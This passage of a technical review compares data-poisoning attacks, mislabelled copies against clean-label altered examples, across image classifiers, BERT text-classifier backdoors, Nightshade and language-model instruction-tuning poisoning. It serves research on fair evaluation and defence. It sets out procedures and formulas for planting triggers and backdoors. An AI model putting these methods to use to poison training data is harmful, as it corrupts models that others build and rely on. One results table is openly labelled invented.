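The 100 copies replaced the 100 images that most opposed the target label, so this attack gained from deleting those images as well as from adding the copies. A trial that only deleted the images would have shown how much of the attack's advantage came from the deletion.

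There is some evidence on this from language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the instruction-response pairs in a fine-tuning dataset. They deleted the selected pairs, doubled their weight, or rewrote only the responses, and then retrained the model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. They repeated this on four models with one to seven billion parameters.

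Deleting the selected examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the influence scores predicted. Rewriting their responses worked much better: the models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave answers. Rewriting the selected examples also had more effect than rewriting the same number of random ones.

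This suggests that most of the effect of the 100 copies came from the wrong labels rather than the deletion. The evidence is only indirect, because Luo and colleagues studied a broad habit of language models, not a single prediction by an image classifier. Their rewriting also left the instructions in place, so it resembles label flipping more than inserting a probe.

It is unclear even whether deleting the images selected in *Infusion* helped or hindered the copies. *Infusion* describes these images as the ones whose removal would most reduce the loss on the target label, which means they work against that label. But its formula scores an image by the effect of giving it more weight, and the paper defines the measured quantity there as the loss. Under that definition, the most negative scores belong to images that already help the target label, and deleting them would have hindered the copies.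 Elsewhere the paper defines the measured quantity as the target label's probability, which fits its description, so the images probably worked against the target label.

### How often the network saw the poison

The tenth epoch contains about 2,813 updates, because the network trains on 45,000 images in batches of 16. A single mislabelled copy is used in only one of these updates, as one of 16 images. If the order is random, about 1,400 more updates follow on average, and any of them can undo some of the copy's effect.

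With 100 copies, the network sees the probe about once every 28 updates, and on average only about 28 updates remain after the last copy. The 100 altered images are spread over the epoch in the same way. Infusion's advantage over one copy therefore comes partly from repetition and timing. A single copy would probably do better if the victim trained on it for many epochs, as in *Truth Serum*.

Rosser and colleagues tested how longer training affects Infusion by restarting from earlier and earlier points, up to a full ten-epoch retraining. Infusion's effect generally shrank with longer retraining. They suggest that the additional updates give the network more chance to recover.

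The paper reports this test for Infusion but not for the copies. The gap between the two attacks would probably widen with longer training, because the copies push the model toward the target label whatever its parameters are.

### The size of the alterations

Rosser and colleagues give the perturbation bound as ε = 1.0. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this bound has no effect, because it lets the attacker turn any picture into any other, including the probe. The other settings may explain why they still describe the alterations as "visually imperceptible". The attacker takes 50 steps of size 0.001. If each step moves a colour value by at most 0.001, the value can change by no more than 0.05 in total, which is far below the stated bound.

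The actual limit depends on the scale of the colour values and on what the step size measures, and the paper specifies neither. Many image classifiers use *standardised* colours, which are divided by their standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is about a quarter of the full range. The table shows what 50 steps would permit under three readings of these details.

| Scale of the colour values | What one step of 0.001 measures | Largest change after 50 steps |
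|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | The change to each colour value | About 13/255 per value |
| Standardised | The change to each colour value | About 3/255 per value |
| 0 to 1 | The length of the change across the whole image | About 0.2/255 per value, if spread evenly |

The first reading is the most natural for this kind of search, and it would put Infusion within the usual range for clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The last would make most changes too small to survive in an ordinary 8-bit image file. (If the attacker instead multiplies the raw gradient by 0.001, the settings alone imply no limit below ε.)

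If the number of steps limited how much the images could change, 100 steps would have allowed changes twice as large, and Infusion might have come closer to matching the 100 copies. The gap between the two attacks therefore depends partly on how far the experimenters chose to move the images.

### Poison made on a different network

Rosser and colleagues also tested whether altered images designed on one network would work on another. They used the small ResNet and a simple convolutional network (CNN) without residual connections. They took three test images for each of the 100 combinations of true class and target label, and tested the poison designed on each network against both networks.

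Poison worked consistently on the type of network it was designed for. On the other type, the effect was weaker and varied greatly from one pair of classes to another. Even so, the target label's probability often rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, compared with at most about 10 for random noise. Poison made on the CNN generally worked better on the ResNet than poison made on the ResNet did on the CNN.

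Those figures probably overstate how well the attack works, because the plots show the best change for each pair of classes, apparently the best of three images. An attacker with only one probe in mind cannot choose the most favourable image afterwards.

### Ciphers and short stories

Rosser and colleagues tried Infusion on two language tasks as well, but without mislabelled examples for comparison.

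In one task, a small transformer with about 4.8 million parameters learned the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. With a shift of 1, "abba" becomes "bccb". The attacker wanted the model to apply a different shift from the one in the prompt. They altered 100 of the 30,000 training examples, which is 0.33%, although the paper gives 0.03%.

A language model converts each character into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attacker made these alterations by adding small amounts to those numbers during retraining, not by changing the text. Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could not do this, since a poisoned document contains only characters. Even with this advantage, the attack rarely changed the model's answer.

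In one example with a 29-letter alphabet, the prompt asked for a shift of 16 and the attacker wanted a shift of 9. The target shift's log-probability relative to the correct shift rose by 2.24, more than any other shift's. This made the target about nine times as likely as before, but the model still gave the correct shift such a high probability that its answer barely changed.

The attack worked better when it could exploit a tendency the model already had. Rosser and colleagues tested every pair of prompted and target shifts for alphabets of 26 and 29 letters, 1,517 pairs in all. Transformers often learn this kind of arithmetic by representing the letters as positions on a circle, using waves of different frequencies. In the 26-letter alphabet, shifts that share a factor with 26 were easier to attack than the others. Because 29 is prime, its shifts lack this weakness, and the attack was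 less successful across the whole alphabet. In both alphabets, the attack also tended to help a target shift more if the model had given it a higher probability to begin with.

The other task used real text, with changes that an attacker could actually make. Rosser and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a language model with about 8 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million simple stories. They wanted it to predict one animal where the story called for another, such as "cat" instead of "bee". They measured success by adding up

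log p("cat") − log p("bee")

over every place in a set of held-out stories where the next word should be "bee". They altered 100 of the 64,000 stories in the last 1,000 training steps and reran those steps. This is 0.16% of the stories in the rerun, but only about 0.005% of the whole collection.

Text has no equivalent of a faint change in colour, so the attacker had to replace whole *tokens*, the words or parts of words that the model takes as input. The search changed about 19 tokens in each story, or roughly 10%. A reader could easily notice this many edits, even if they did not reveal what the attacker wanted. In one story from the "bee" to "cat" attack, the search removed the word "cat" and added "bee" and "hive", whereas someone writing explicit examples would do the opposite.

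Across the 90 pairs of different animals, the measure rose by 42.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 39.9. This rise is a sum over many places in the text, so each prediction may have changed only slightly. The target animal gained more probability than the eight animals outside the pair, so the effect was at least partly specific to the target. But the target became more likely than the correct animal in only about 0.1% of the places tested.

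## What must be held equal in a fair comparison

A comparison of the two attacks can serve two purposes, and each needs its own design. A researcher studying strength may want to know which attack changes a model more for the same number of poisoned examples. A company assessing threats to the models it trains may want to know which attack to fear from a particular adversary, such as a stranger who posts pictures online or a contractor who labels them.

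A test of how strongly each attack affects the model can give the two attackers unequal powers. The experimenter can add mislabelled copies to the data even if no real attacker could, because the aim is to learn how the model responds. The experimental conditions still have to be the same for both attacks, or the result will partly reflect the differences in conditions.

A test of threat has to start by specifying what the adversary can change, what they know about the model, how much computing power they have, and which checks the data must pass before training. It should then compare the best version of each attack that this adversary could carry out, even if that means comparing three mislabelled copies with 500 altered images. Measuring only an attack's strength can overstate the threat. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) found that a few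 mislabelled copies could change almost every prediction of two models that classify rows of a table, but a simple search for duplicates would have caught every copy.

### How the conditions change the ranking

Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original tests of several attacks as closely as they could, then changed one condition at a time. The table shows success rates for feature collision and for the polytope attack of Zhu and colleagues. Adam and SGD are two common rules for updating a network's parameters, and Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

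| Condition | Feature collision | Polytope attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Network pretrained with augmentation and Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Network pretrained with augmentation and SGD | 51% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (same as the original) |
| ε = 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Network pretrained on other images (CIFAR-100) | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's network of a different type from the proxy | 4% | 16% |
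| Probe flipped left to right at test time | 7% | 40% |

The 92% and 88% in the first row come from different experiments. For feature collision, the victim retrained every layer of a small, older type of network, and the attacker altered 50 images with no hard limit on the changes. For the polytope attack, the victim retrained only the final layer of a ResNet-18 on 500 images, and the attacker altered five of them within a limit of ε = 25.5/255.

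Which attack does better depends on the test conditions. Feature collision leads by 32 points under SGD with augmentation, but the polytope attack leads by 73 points at ε = 8/255. The lead under SGD may be larger, because an appendix gives the polytope attack 12% instead of 19%. Augmentation is the likely cause of feature collision's fall from 92% to 51%, although the experimenters also began normalising the colours in that test. SGD does not explain the fall, since the attack did no better with Adam. For the polytope attack, switching from Adam to SGD also seems to have made a difference.

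Some of the original success also depended on visibly corrupted images, including the unrecognisable cat mentioned earlier and an aeroplane that the polytope attack covered in heavy noise. When perturbations were limited to 8/255, feature collision almost stopped working.

### Why a percentage is not enough

Researchers usually give the poisoning budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the dataset.

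| Altered images | Feature collision | Polytope attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% |

With 1% of the images altered, the polytope attack does better on small datasets and feature collision does better on large ones. Each attack kept its original set-up in these tests, but the ranking also reversed when both ran under identical conditions. The polytope attack led by 19% to 2% with five altered images, while feature collision led by 14% to 2% with 250.

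Comparing attacks at a fixed number of altered images is no more reliable. Under the same conditions, feature collision with 250 altered images succeeded in 14% of trials when the training set had 25,000 images, and in 93% when it had 2,500. The smaller set had 250 images per class, so the attacker altered as many images as a whole class contains.

Backdoors in language models seem to depend less on dataset size than some other attacks do. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites earlier evidence that as few as 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor, regardless of model or dataset size. Because attacks differ in this way, a fair comparison should test both kinds of poisoning on the same dataset and report the number of poisoned examples, the size of the dataset and the share of each class that the attacker changed.

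### The standardised benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark to compare attacks fairly. Every attack gets the same randomly chosen probes, the same images to alter and the same bound of 8/255. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the victim either trains a final layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them altered, or trains a whole network from scratch with 500 altered images. The final-layer tests use a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, which the attacker may or may not know. The Tiny ImageNet tests follow the same plan with 250 altered images.

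| Dataset and attack | Final layer, known network | Final layer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10: polytope attack | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10: Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10: gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Tiny ImageNet: feature collision | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Tiny ImageNet: polytope attack | 14% | 1% | 0% |
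| Tiny ImageNet: Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Tiny ImageNet: gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 32% |

The benchmark also includes two clean-label backdoor attacks, neither of which succeeded in more than 10% of trials. An appendix gives slightly lower success rates against the known CIFAR-10 network, 16% for feature collision and 24% for the polytope attack, but the attacks rank in the same order.

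Small differences in the table mean little. A success rate p measured over N trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 5 percentage points for a rate of 50% over 100 trials. The from-scratch tests on Tiny ImageNet had only 25 trials, so Bullseye Polytope's lead of 12 percentage points over gradient matching could easily be due to chance.

None of these attacks uses mislabelled copies, so the benchmark cannot show whether copies are stronger than altered images. It does help researchers choose a strong clean-label attack to compare with the copies: Bullseye Polytope when the victim trains only a final layer, and gradient matching when the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10. Using feature collision instead would overstate the copies' relative strength.

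Later benchmarks cover other kinds of training. *SoK* (2025) compares attacks on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Some of the attackers manipulate their data, and others tamper with the training itself. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests poisoned instructions for language models, varying one factor at a time, such as whether the model must learn a fixed word or any word from a category, or how often that word appears in each poisoned example. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still found that results across the field were hard to compare because studies used different datasets and measures.

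### Conditions to match

What counts as equal depends on whether the experiment is about strength or threat.

| Condition | To compare strength | To compare threats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | The same number in the same dataset | As many as the adversary could manage with each attack |
| Insertion or replacement | The same for both, with the same examples removed | Whatever the adversary's access permits |
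| Training | The same starting point, length, data order and augmentation | The victim's normal procedure, repeated from several starting points |
| Knowledge of the probe | The exact image for both | The pictures the adversary would really have |
| Knowledge of the model | Full knowledge is acceptable if the results mention it | A realistic proxy and a fixed amount of computing |
| Checks on the data | None | The victim's normal checks |
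| Side effects | The same measures for both | Any damage the victim would notice |
| Outcome | Change in probability or log-odds, and changed predictions | The outcome the adversary wants |

Clean-label poisoning replaces each original image with an altered version, so in a test of strength the mislabelled copies should replace the same originals. Inserting poisoned examples instead keeps the clean data the same however many are added. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) uses this method. Alparslan replaced random examples, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed without systematically removing examples that resemble the probe.

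The length of training can affect two attacks differently. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the responses they had identified as most helpful to a behaviour using influence estimates, the effect was often large early in training and then faded. Rewriting the responses estimated to be most harmful to the behaviour could have an effect that built up more slowly and kept growing. Researchers who measure only once could therefore rank the attacks differently depending on when they stop training. They should measure both attacks throughout training and show the model each kind of poison equally often and at the same points.

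Augmentation probably favours the mislabelled copies. Every flipped or cropped version of the probe keeps the wrong label, while flipping or cropping a clean-label image may weaken its calculated pattern. An experiment without augmentation may therefore overstate how well clean-label poisoning works compared with mislabelled copies.

**Knowledge.** The results for flipped probes show how much a clean-label attack can depend on having the exact picture. Knowing the model also matters far more to the clean-label attacker, because mislabelled copies need no proxy model. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 8.5% when the victim used a network unfamiliar to the attacker.

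**The probes themselves.** Both attacks should face the same pairs of probe and target label. Xu and colleagues, who found large differences between easy and hard probes, also propose a way to measure the difficulty of each pair before any attack. They take one gradient step on a clean model, using the probe with the target label, and find the smallest step size that changes the prediction:

δ = min{η > 0 : the model with parameters θ − η∇θL(f(x_p, θ), y_t) predicts y_t}.

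This gradient is exactly what a mislabelled copy would contribute, so δ measures how strongly a copy would have to influence the model. Researchers could use δ to sort the pairs into easy and hard groups and report results for each. δ may predict the success of copies better than that of altered images, because altered images can only approximate this gradient.

**Side effects.** A fair comparison should include accuracy on the probe's class and on the images most like the probe, because overall accuracy can hide damage there. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, overall accuracy hid most of the damage to trucks.

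The outcome of both attacks should be measured the same way, because the choice of measure can change which attack looks stronger. Suppose one attack raises the probability of "ship" from 1% to 45%, but "car" still has 50%. Another raises "ship" from 30% to 40% while "car" falls from 35% to 30%. The first attack raises the probability of "ship" by 44 points and the second by only 10, but only the second changes the prediction to "ship".

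Matching the poisoning rate does not make a comparison fair if the attacks aim at different outcomes. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping with a backdoor at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. At 20%, random label flips lowered a logistic regression's accuracy on handwritten digits by 7 points. The backdoor lowered it by only a quarter of a point, but the model gave the attacker's label to 98.8% of the images with the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer judged the backdoor more dangerous, but their attackers had different goals, and the backdoor attacker could also alter images in training and at test time. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether a wrong label or an altered image has more effect.

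### Controls that separate the causes

If an attacker replaces 100 training images with mislabelled copies of the car photograph, the model may change its prediction because the original images are gone, because the new labels are wrong, or because the photograph itself is now in the training data. The following controls help separate these causes.

- **Delete the 100 chosen images and add nothing.** Any change in the prediction comes from losing those images.
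- **Keep the chosen images but change their labels to "ship".** This has the same wrong labels in the same places as the mislabelled copies, but without the probe. The difference between the two results is the effect of using the probe's picture.
- **Replace them with other pictures of similar cars, labelled "ship".** This shows how much the attack depends on having the exact photograph.
- **Replace them with copies of the probe labelled "car".** The pictures are now the same as in the attack, so any difference comes from the label.
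- **Vary the number of mislabelled copies.** This shows how many copies have the same effect as a given number of altered images.

Luo and colleagues used the first control when testing whether a language model refuses harmful requests. The model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a set of such requests, where a higher score means safer behaviour. Deleting the examples that the influence estimates rated most helpful to refusal lowered the score to 0.83, and deleting random examples lowered it to 0.81. The chosen examples therefore mattered no more to refusal than random ones.

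Rewriting responses in random examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.63, while doing the same to the examples rated most helpful lowered it to 0.42. About half of the total fall came from the rewriting itself, and the other half from choosing which examples to rewrite. An image experiment could use the same control by also applying each attack to randomly chosen images.

Alparslan ran the control with correctly labelled copies. The study covers 30 two-class datasets and two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN. These models predict a row's label from other labelled rows supplied with it, without training on those rows. Alparslan replaced one to five of the supplied rows, picked at random, with exact copies of the probe. The same rows were replaced in both versions of the test, once with wrongly labelled copies and once with correctly labelled ones.

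One wrongly labelled copy changed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Correctly labelled copies made only one correct prediction wrong in the whole study, so the wrong label caused the effect. But a single correctly labelled copy also corrected 79% of TabICL's original mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. The difference between wrongly and correctly labelled copies therefore combines the harm from the wrong label with the benefit from the correct one. To separate the two, researchers also need a test without any copies.

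In the same study, adding up to five wrongly labelled copies changed the models' ability to separate the two classes in other test rows by at most 0.001 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How many copies equal the altered images?

To compare the attacks at different strengths, researchers can measure an *equivalent number of copies*. Let E(r) be the average effect of r mislabelled copies, and let A be the average effect of n altered images on the same probes. The equivalent number r* is the one for which

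E(r*) = A.

If 100 altered images have the same effect as seven copies, then r* is 7 and one copy has about the same effect as 14 altered images. The copies should replace random training images, so that r* does not also depend on removing a special set. E(r) usually does not equal A exactly at any tested r, so r* must be interpolated.

The comparison should include some numbers of poisoned examples at which the effect is still growing. In Alparslan's experiment, one copy changed TabPFN's predictions 12 percentage points more often than TabICL's. Five copies changed both models' predictions 99% of the time, so an experiment with only five copies would have missed the difference.

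The result also holds only for the model it was measured on. Alparslan trained three ordinary classifiers on the same data. One wrongly labelled copy changed 98.7% of the correct predictions in a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), but only 1.8% in a logistic regression.

The following results are **invented** to show how the controls work together. Suppose researchers test 200 pairs of probe and target label, using only probes that the clean model classifies correctly. For each pair, they choose 100 training images, change the data in one of the ways listed, and train from scratch. The last column gives accuracy on other test images from the probe's class.

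| Training data (invented results) | Rise in the target label's log-odds | Predictions changed to the target label | Accuracy on the probe's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0 | 0% | 90% |
| Chosen images deleted | 0.4 | 2% | 90% |
| Chosen images altered, labels unchanged | 3.0 | 24% | 90% |
| Chosen images given the target label | 2.2 | 15% | 84% |
| Chosen images replaced with mislabelled similar images | 3.8 | 34% | 82% |
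| Chosen images replaced with correctly labelled copies | −2.6 | 0% | 90% |
| Chosen images replaced with mislabelled copies | 6.8 | 82% | 89% |
| 5 random images replaced with mislabelled copies | 2.6 | 20% | 90% |
| 10 random images replaced with mislabelled copies | 3.4 | 29% | 90% |
| 100 random images replaced with mislabelled copies | 6.4 | 78% | 89% |

Replacing the chosen images with mislabelled copies raises the log-odds by 6.8. Deleting the same images without adding copies raises them by only 0.4, so the deletion explains little of the effect. Replacing 100 random images instead still raises the log-odds by 6.4, which supports the same conclusion.

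Wrong labels on the chosen images achieve 2.2. Putting the probe there as well adds 4.6, so in this example most of the copies' strength comes from using the probe itself. Similar images with the wrong label achieve 3.8 but also lower accuracy on the probe's class by eight points, so using the exact photograph makes the attack stronger and more selective.

Compared with deletion, the wrongly labelled copies raise the log-odds by 6.4 and the correctly labelled copies lower them by 3.0. The gap between the two is 9.4, which is larger than the whole effect of the attack, so reporting only the gap would overstate the effect of the wrong labels.

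The 100 altered images raise the log-odds by 3.0, halfway between the results for five and ten copies, so linear interpolation gives an r* of 7.5. The altered images change 24% of predictions, compared with 20% for five copies and 29% for ten, which gives an r* of about 7.2. With 200 pairs, the 24% has a standard error of about 3 points, which corresponds to a range of roughly 5.6 to 8.9 copies before allowing for errors in the other two rates. It would be reasonable to report r* as "between five and ten".

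Per example, the mislabelled copies are therefore more than ten times as strong as the altered images in these invented results. But suppose the adversary can alter 100 images and get only two mislabelled copies past the people who check the labels. Two copies would have less effect than five, and five already have less effect than the altered images, so the company should worry more about the altered images. If the adversary could insert ten copies unnoticed, the company should worry more about the copies.

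## Direct comparisons in text classifiers, image generators and language models

Backdoor attacks on text classifiers are a real case of the trade-off between a few mislabelled examples and many correctly labelled ones. The mislabelled examples are ordinary training texts to which the attacker adds a trigger and a wrong label. They are not copies of a test input, because a backdoor has no probe.

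Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, trained BERT on poisoned data for three tasks: judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether an email is spam (Enron). The trigger was a meaningless string such as "cf". In one attack, they inserted the trigger into texts from outside the target class and gave those texts the target label. They call this label flipping, although the attacker also changes the text. In the clean-label attack, they inserted the trigger into texts already in the target class and kept the labels.

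Both kinds of poison contain the same trigger and stored label, and differ only in whether the rest of the text fits that label. This comparison is therefore better controlled than the one on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many poisoned examples each attack needed for a success rate close to 100%.

| Task | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (60,614 training sentences) | Fewer than 300 | Almost 3,000 |
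| MNLI (392,702 training pairs) | Fewer than 300 | 1,500 |
| Enron | Fewer than 300 | More than 10,000 |

Gupta and Krishna say that clean-label attacks usually need eight to ten times as many examples as attacks with mislabelled copies, but their own results vary more widely. The clean-label attack needed about ten times as many on SST-2, at least five times as many on MNLI and over 30 times as many on Enron. On Enron, all the added emails were labelled "not spam", which unbalanced the training data, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 52.5%.

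### Why a correct example teaches the trigger weakly

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, give a formula that helps explain the gap. They consider a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. It gives a text the probability

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

of being positive, where x_i is the number of times phrase i occurs and w_i is its weight. When the classifier trains on a text labelled "positive", the weight of the trigger phrase rises in proportion to

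x_T (1 − p),

where x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs.

For the trigger "James Bond", one of the paper's example sentences is "James Bond is a classic tale of loyalty and love." It mentions the trigger once, and a language model rates it 92% likely to be positive, so the product is 1 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.08. The other words already account for the label, so the classifier learns little about the trigger. A hostile sentence with one mention of the trigger might be rated only 2% likely to be positive. If it were labelled "positive", the product would be 0.98, about 12 times as much.

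A correctly labelled sentence can have a strong effect if the attacker chooses it well. Another example, "The new James Bond somehow pairs James Bond with James Bond?", has three mentions and a rating p of 22%, which gives 3 × (1 − 0.22) = 2.34. A mislabelled sentence with a single mention cannot reach that value, because 1 − p is never greater than 1. But an attacker who controls labels can also use three mentions and get close to 3. For the same number of mentions, the most effective mislabelled text still has a stronger effect than the most effective correctly labelled text, but the difference is smaller than it would be for randomly chosen texts.

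The formula describes a single training step of a very simple model. As the trigger's weight grows, p rises for every poisoned text and each further step has less effect.

### Making and choosing harder examples

Gupta and Krishna's improved clean-label attack raises 1 − p by rewording the texts. A program called BertAttack replaces words in a correctly labelled text until a proxy model misclassifies it. The attacker then inserts the trigger. In one example, "extravagant confidence" becomes "extreme confidence". The proxy now classifies the sentence as negative, but the attacker keeps the label "positive".

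This cut the clean-label budget to as little as a fifth. A fifth of 3,000 is 600, which is still at least twice the budget for mislabelled sentences on SST-2. An appendix suggests a smaller gap. It reports a budget of about 1,000 for a trigger disguised as a bracketed number, such as "(42)". That is almost three times the budget for a simple trigger, which would therefore be roughly 350.

The attack is clean-label only if people still accept the labels after the rewording. Gupta and Krishna rely on BertAttack to preserve the meaning and report no check by human readers. Reworded phrases such as "extreme confidence" may no longer be praise.

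*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes an attack that selects difficult texts instead of creating them. The attacker trains a proxy model on the victim's data and uses it to estimate the probability that each text in the target class belongs to that class. The attacker inserts the trigger into the texts with the lowest probabilities. Two other strategies select texts with probabilities just above or just below 50%.

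The experiments covered four kinds of trigger, three datasets and four types of model, with 2% of the training data poisoned each time. The triggers were a fixed sentence, a rare word, a Biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. Across the 48 combinations, choosing the least likely texts raised the average success rate from 42.2% to 67.7%, while the strategies based on the 50% threshold raised it to 55.2% and 53.1%.

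| Victim's model | Random texts | Least likely texts |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of network) | 58% | 61% |
| BERT | 42% | 72% |
| DistilBERT | 49% | 76% |
| RoBERTa | 19% | 61% |

Failed training runs probably account for part of this gain. In six of the 48 combinations, the attack with random texts had a success rate of exactly zero. In five of these, the model's accuracy on clean hate-speech data was 86.0%, and in the sixth its accuracy on SST-2 was 49.9%. A model could get these scores by giving every text the same label, and such a model cannot respond to any trigger. Without these six combinations, the average gain falls from 25.5 to about 19.5 percentage points.

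Some of the chosen texts may also have had wrong labels from the start. When Wan and colleagues searched for texts labelled positive that a model rated as negative, they found many that were mislabelled and removed them by hand. Kirci and Gursoy's method looks for the same kind of disagreement but does not include a step to remove mislabelled texts. A poisoned text that was already mislabelled is clean-label only in the loose sense that the attacker did not change its label.

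The success rate also depends on the proxy used to choose the texts. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, texts chosen with an LSTM produced success rates of 5% and 0% against RoBERTa on the two review datasets, while texts chosen with BERT produced 90% and 74%.

Kirci and Gursoy show that clean-label attacks can be made much stronger without poisoning more examples. They did not run an attack with changed labels, however, so their study does not show how much of the gap between the two kinds of attack remains. The gap may have been small in some of their tests to begin with. The version of SST-2 they used had only 6,920 training sentences, and inserting rare words into 138 of them, chosen at random, already succeeded 93% of the time against BERT.

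### Label-consistent backdoors in images

A trigger on a correctly labelled image faces the same obstacle. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) starts from the standard image backdoor, in which the attacker adds a small black-and-white pattern to random pictures and gives them all the target label. For example, a picture of a truck with the pattern in its corner might be labelled "bird". Nothing else in the picture supports that label, so the network has to rely on the pattern.

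When Turner and colleagues added the pattern only to pictures of birds, the network could recognise the birds and ignore it. They tried this with each class as the target. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, or 1,250 pictures, the attack passed a 50% success rate for only one of the ten classes. (FLIP gets around the obstacle from the other side, by changing labels and leaving the trigger out of the training data.)

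Their solution is to make the birds harder to recognise before adding the pattern. They did this in two ways.

The first uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns points in an abstract space into pictures. The attacker finds the points that best reproduce a picture of a bird and a picture from another class, then generates a new picture from a point between them. If that point is close to the bird's, the new picture still looks like a bird but has some features of the other class.

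The second uses an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change calculated to make a trained classifier fail. The attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

L(f(x′, θ), y), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label and θ are the parameters of a proxy model. The attacker then adds the pattern and keeps the label "bird".

This alteration only weakens the competing evidence, so that the network learns the pattern instead. Unlike the alterations in feature collision or gradient matching, it does not need to move the model toward a wrong answer for any particular picture. Gupta and Krishna's reworded sentences work in the same way.

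Turner and colleagues also made the pattern fainter and repeated it in all four corners, so that random flips and crops during training could not remove it. At test time, the attacker can use the pattern at full strength even if the training pictures contained only the faint version.

*HaS-Nets* (2020), a study of a defence, tested the GAN version with a quarter of the target class poisoned. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The CIFAR-10 rate is far higher than the roughly 50% or less that Turner and colleagues got from unaltered bird pictures with the same proportion poisoned. *HaS-Nets* still describes the attack as weaker than conventional backdoors and presents this as a trade-off for being less conspicuous.

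### Nightshade and mismatched captions

Text-to-image generators learn from captioned pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compares two attacks meant to make these models draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog. The first is a simple attack that uses mismatched captions, and the second, Nightshade, uses poisoned pictures that look correctly captioned.

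The simple attack pairs captions with the wrong images, for example captions that mention dogs with pictures of cats. Shan and colleagues tested it on 121 objects and artistic styles. They trained one model from scratch on a million pairs, which included an average of 2,260 clean pairs related to each concept. Adding 500 mismatched pairs for a concept gave a success rate of 77%, and adding 1,000 gave 92%. They also continued training three pretrained models on 100,000 new pairs, and 750 mismatched pairs then gave a success rate of about 85%.

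Nightshade creates its poison in three steps.

1. The attacker collects real pictures of dogs with captions and keeps the captions closest in meaning to "dog", according to a text model.
2. The attacker asks an image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times, which produces very typical cats.
3. The attacker alters each dog picture slightly so that its internal features match those of one of the generated cats.

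If x is the dog picture, x_a the generated cat and F the generator's feature extractor, the third step minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(d(δ) − 0.07, 0).

Here d measures how different the altered picture would look to a person. The second term is zero until the visible difference passes a fixed limit, and α sets the penalty beyond it. The formula resembles the one for feature collision, with a typical cat in place of the probe.

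Nightshade succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures, and more than 84% with 200. Shan and colleagues estimate that Nightshade needs about 100 poisoned pictures, less than a fifth of the number needed with mismatched pairs. In this comparison, the less conspicuous attack needed fewer examples, the reverse of the result for text classifiers.

But Nightshade differs from the simple attack in its captions and its use of typical cats, as well as in the alterations. To see whether altering pictures would be enough, Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze, a tool that alters artworks to stop models from imitating an artist's style. The adapted version needed 800 pictures, about as many as the simple attack. Nightshade's advantage therefore probably comes mostly from its consistency. Its examples all push the model the same way, whereas ordinary pictures and captions vary a lot and pull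 it in different directions.

An attacker free to use mismatched captions could be just as consistent by pairing the unaltered generated cats with the selected dog captions. The main comparison does not include this attack, but there is good reason to expect it to work at least as well, because Nightshade's altered dogs imitate those cats and Shan and colleagues aim only for "the same poison effect". Their results show that a carefully optimised attack with altered pictures works better than an unoptimised one with mismatched captions, but do not establish which would be more effective if both were optimised.

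Nightshade is also an unusual clean-label attack because the picture has the role that the label has in a classifier. A text-to-image generator receives a caption and learns to output a picture. Many of these generators learn to produce compressed features instead of colour values, so a dog picture with a cat's features is nearly the same training target as a real cat picture. The model therefore trains on something close to a dog caption paired with a cat picture, even though a person checking the data sees a dog with a correct caption.

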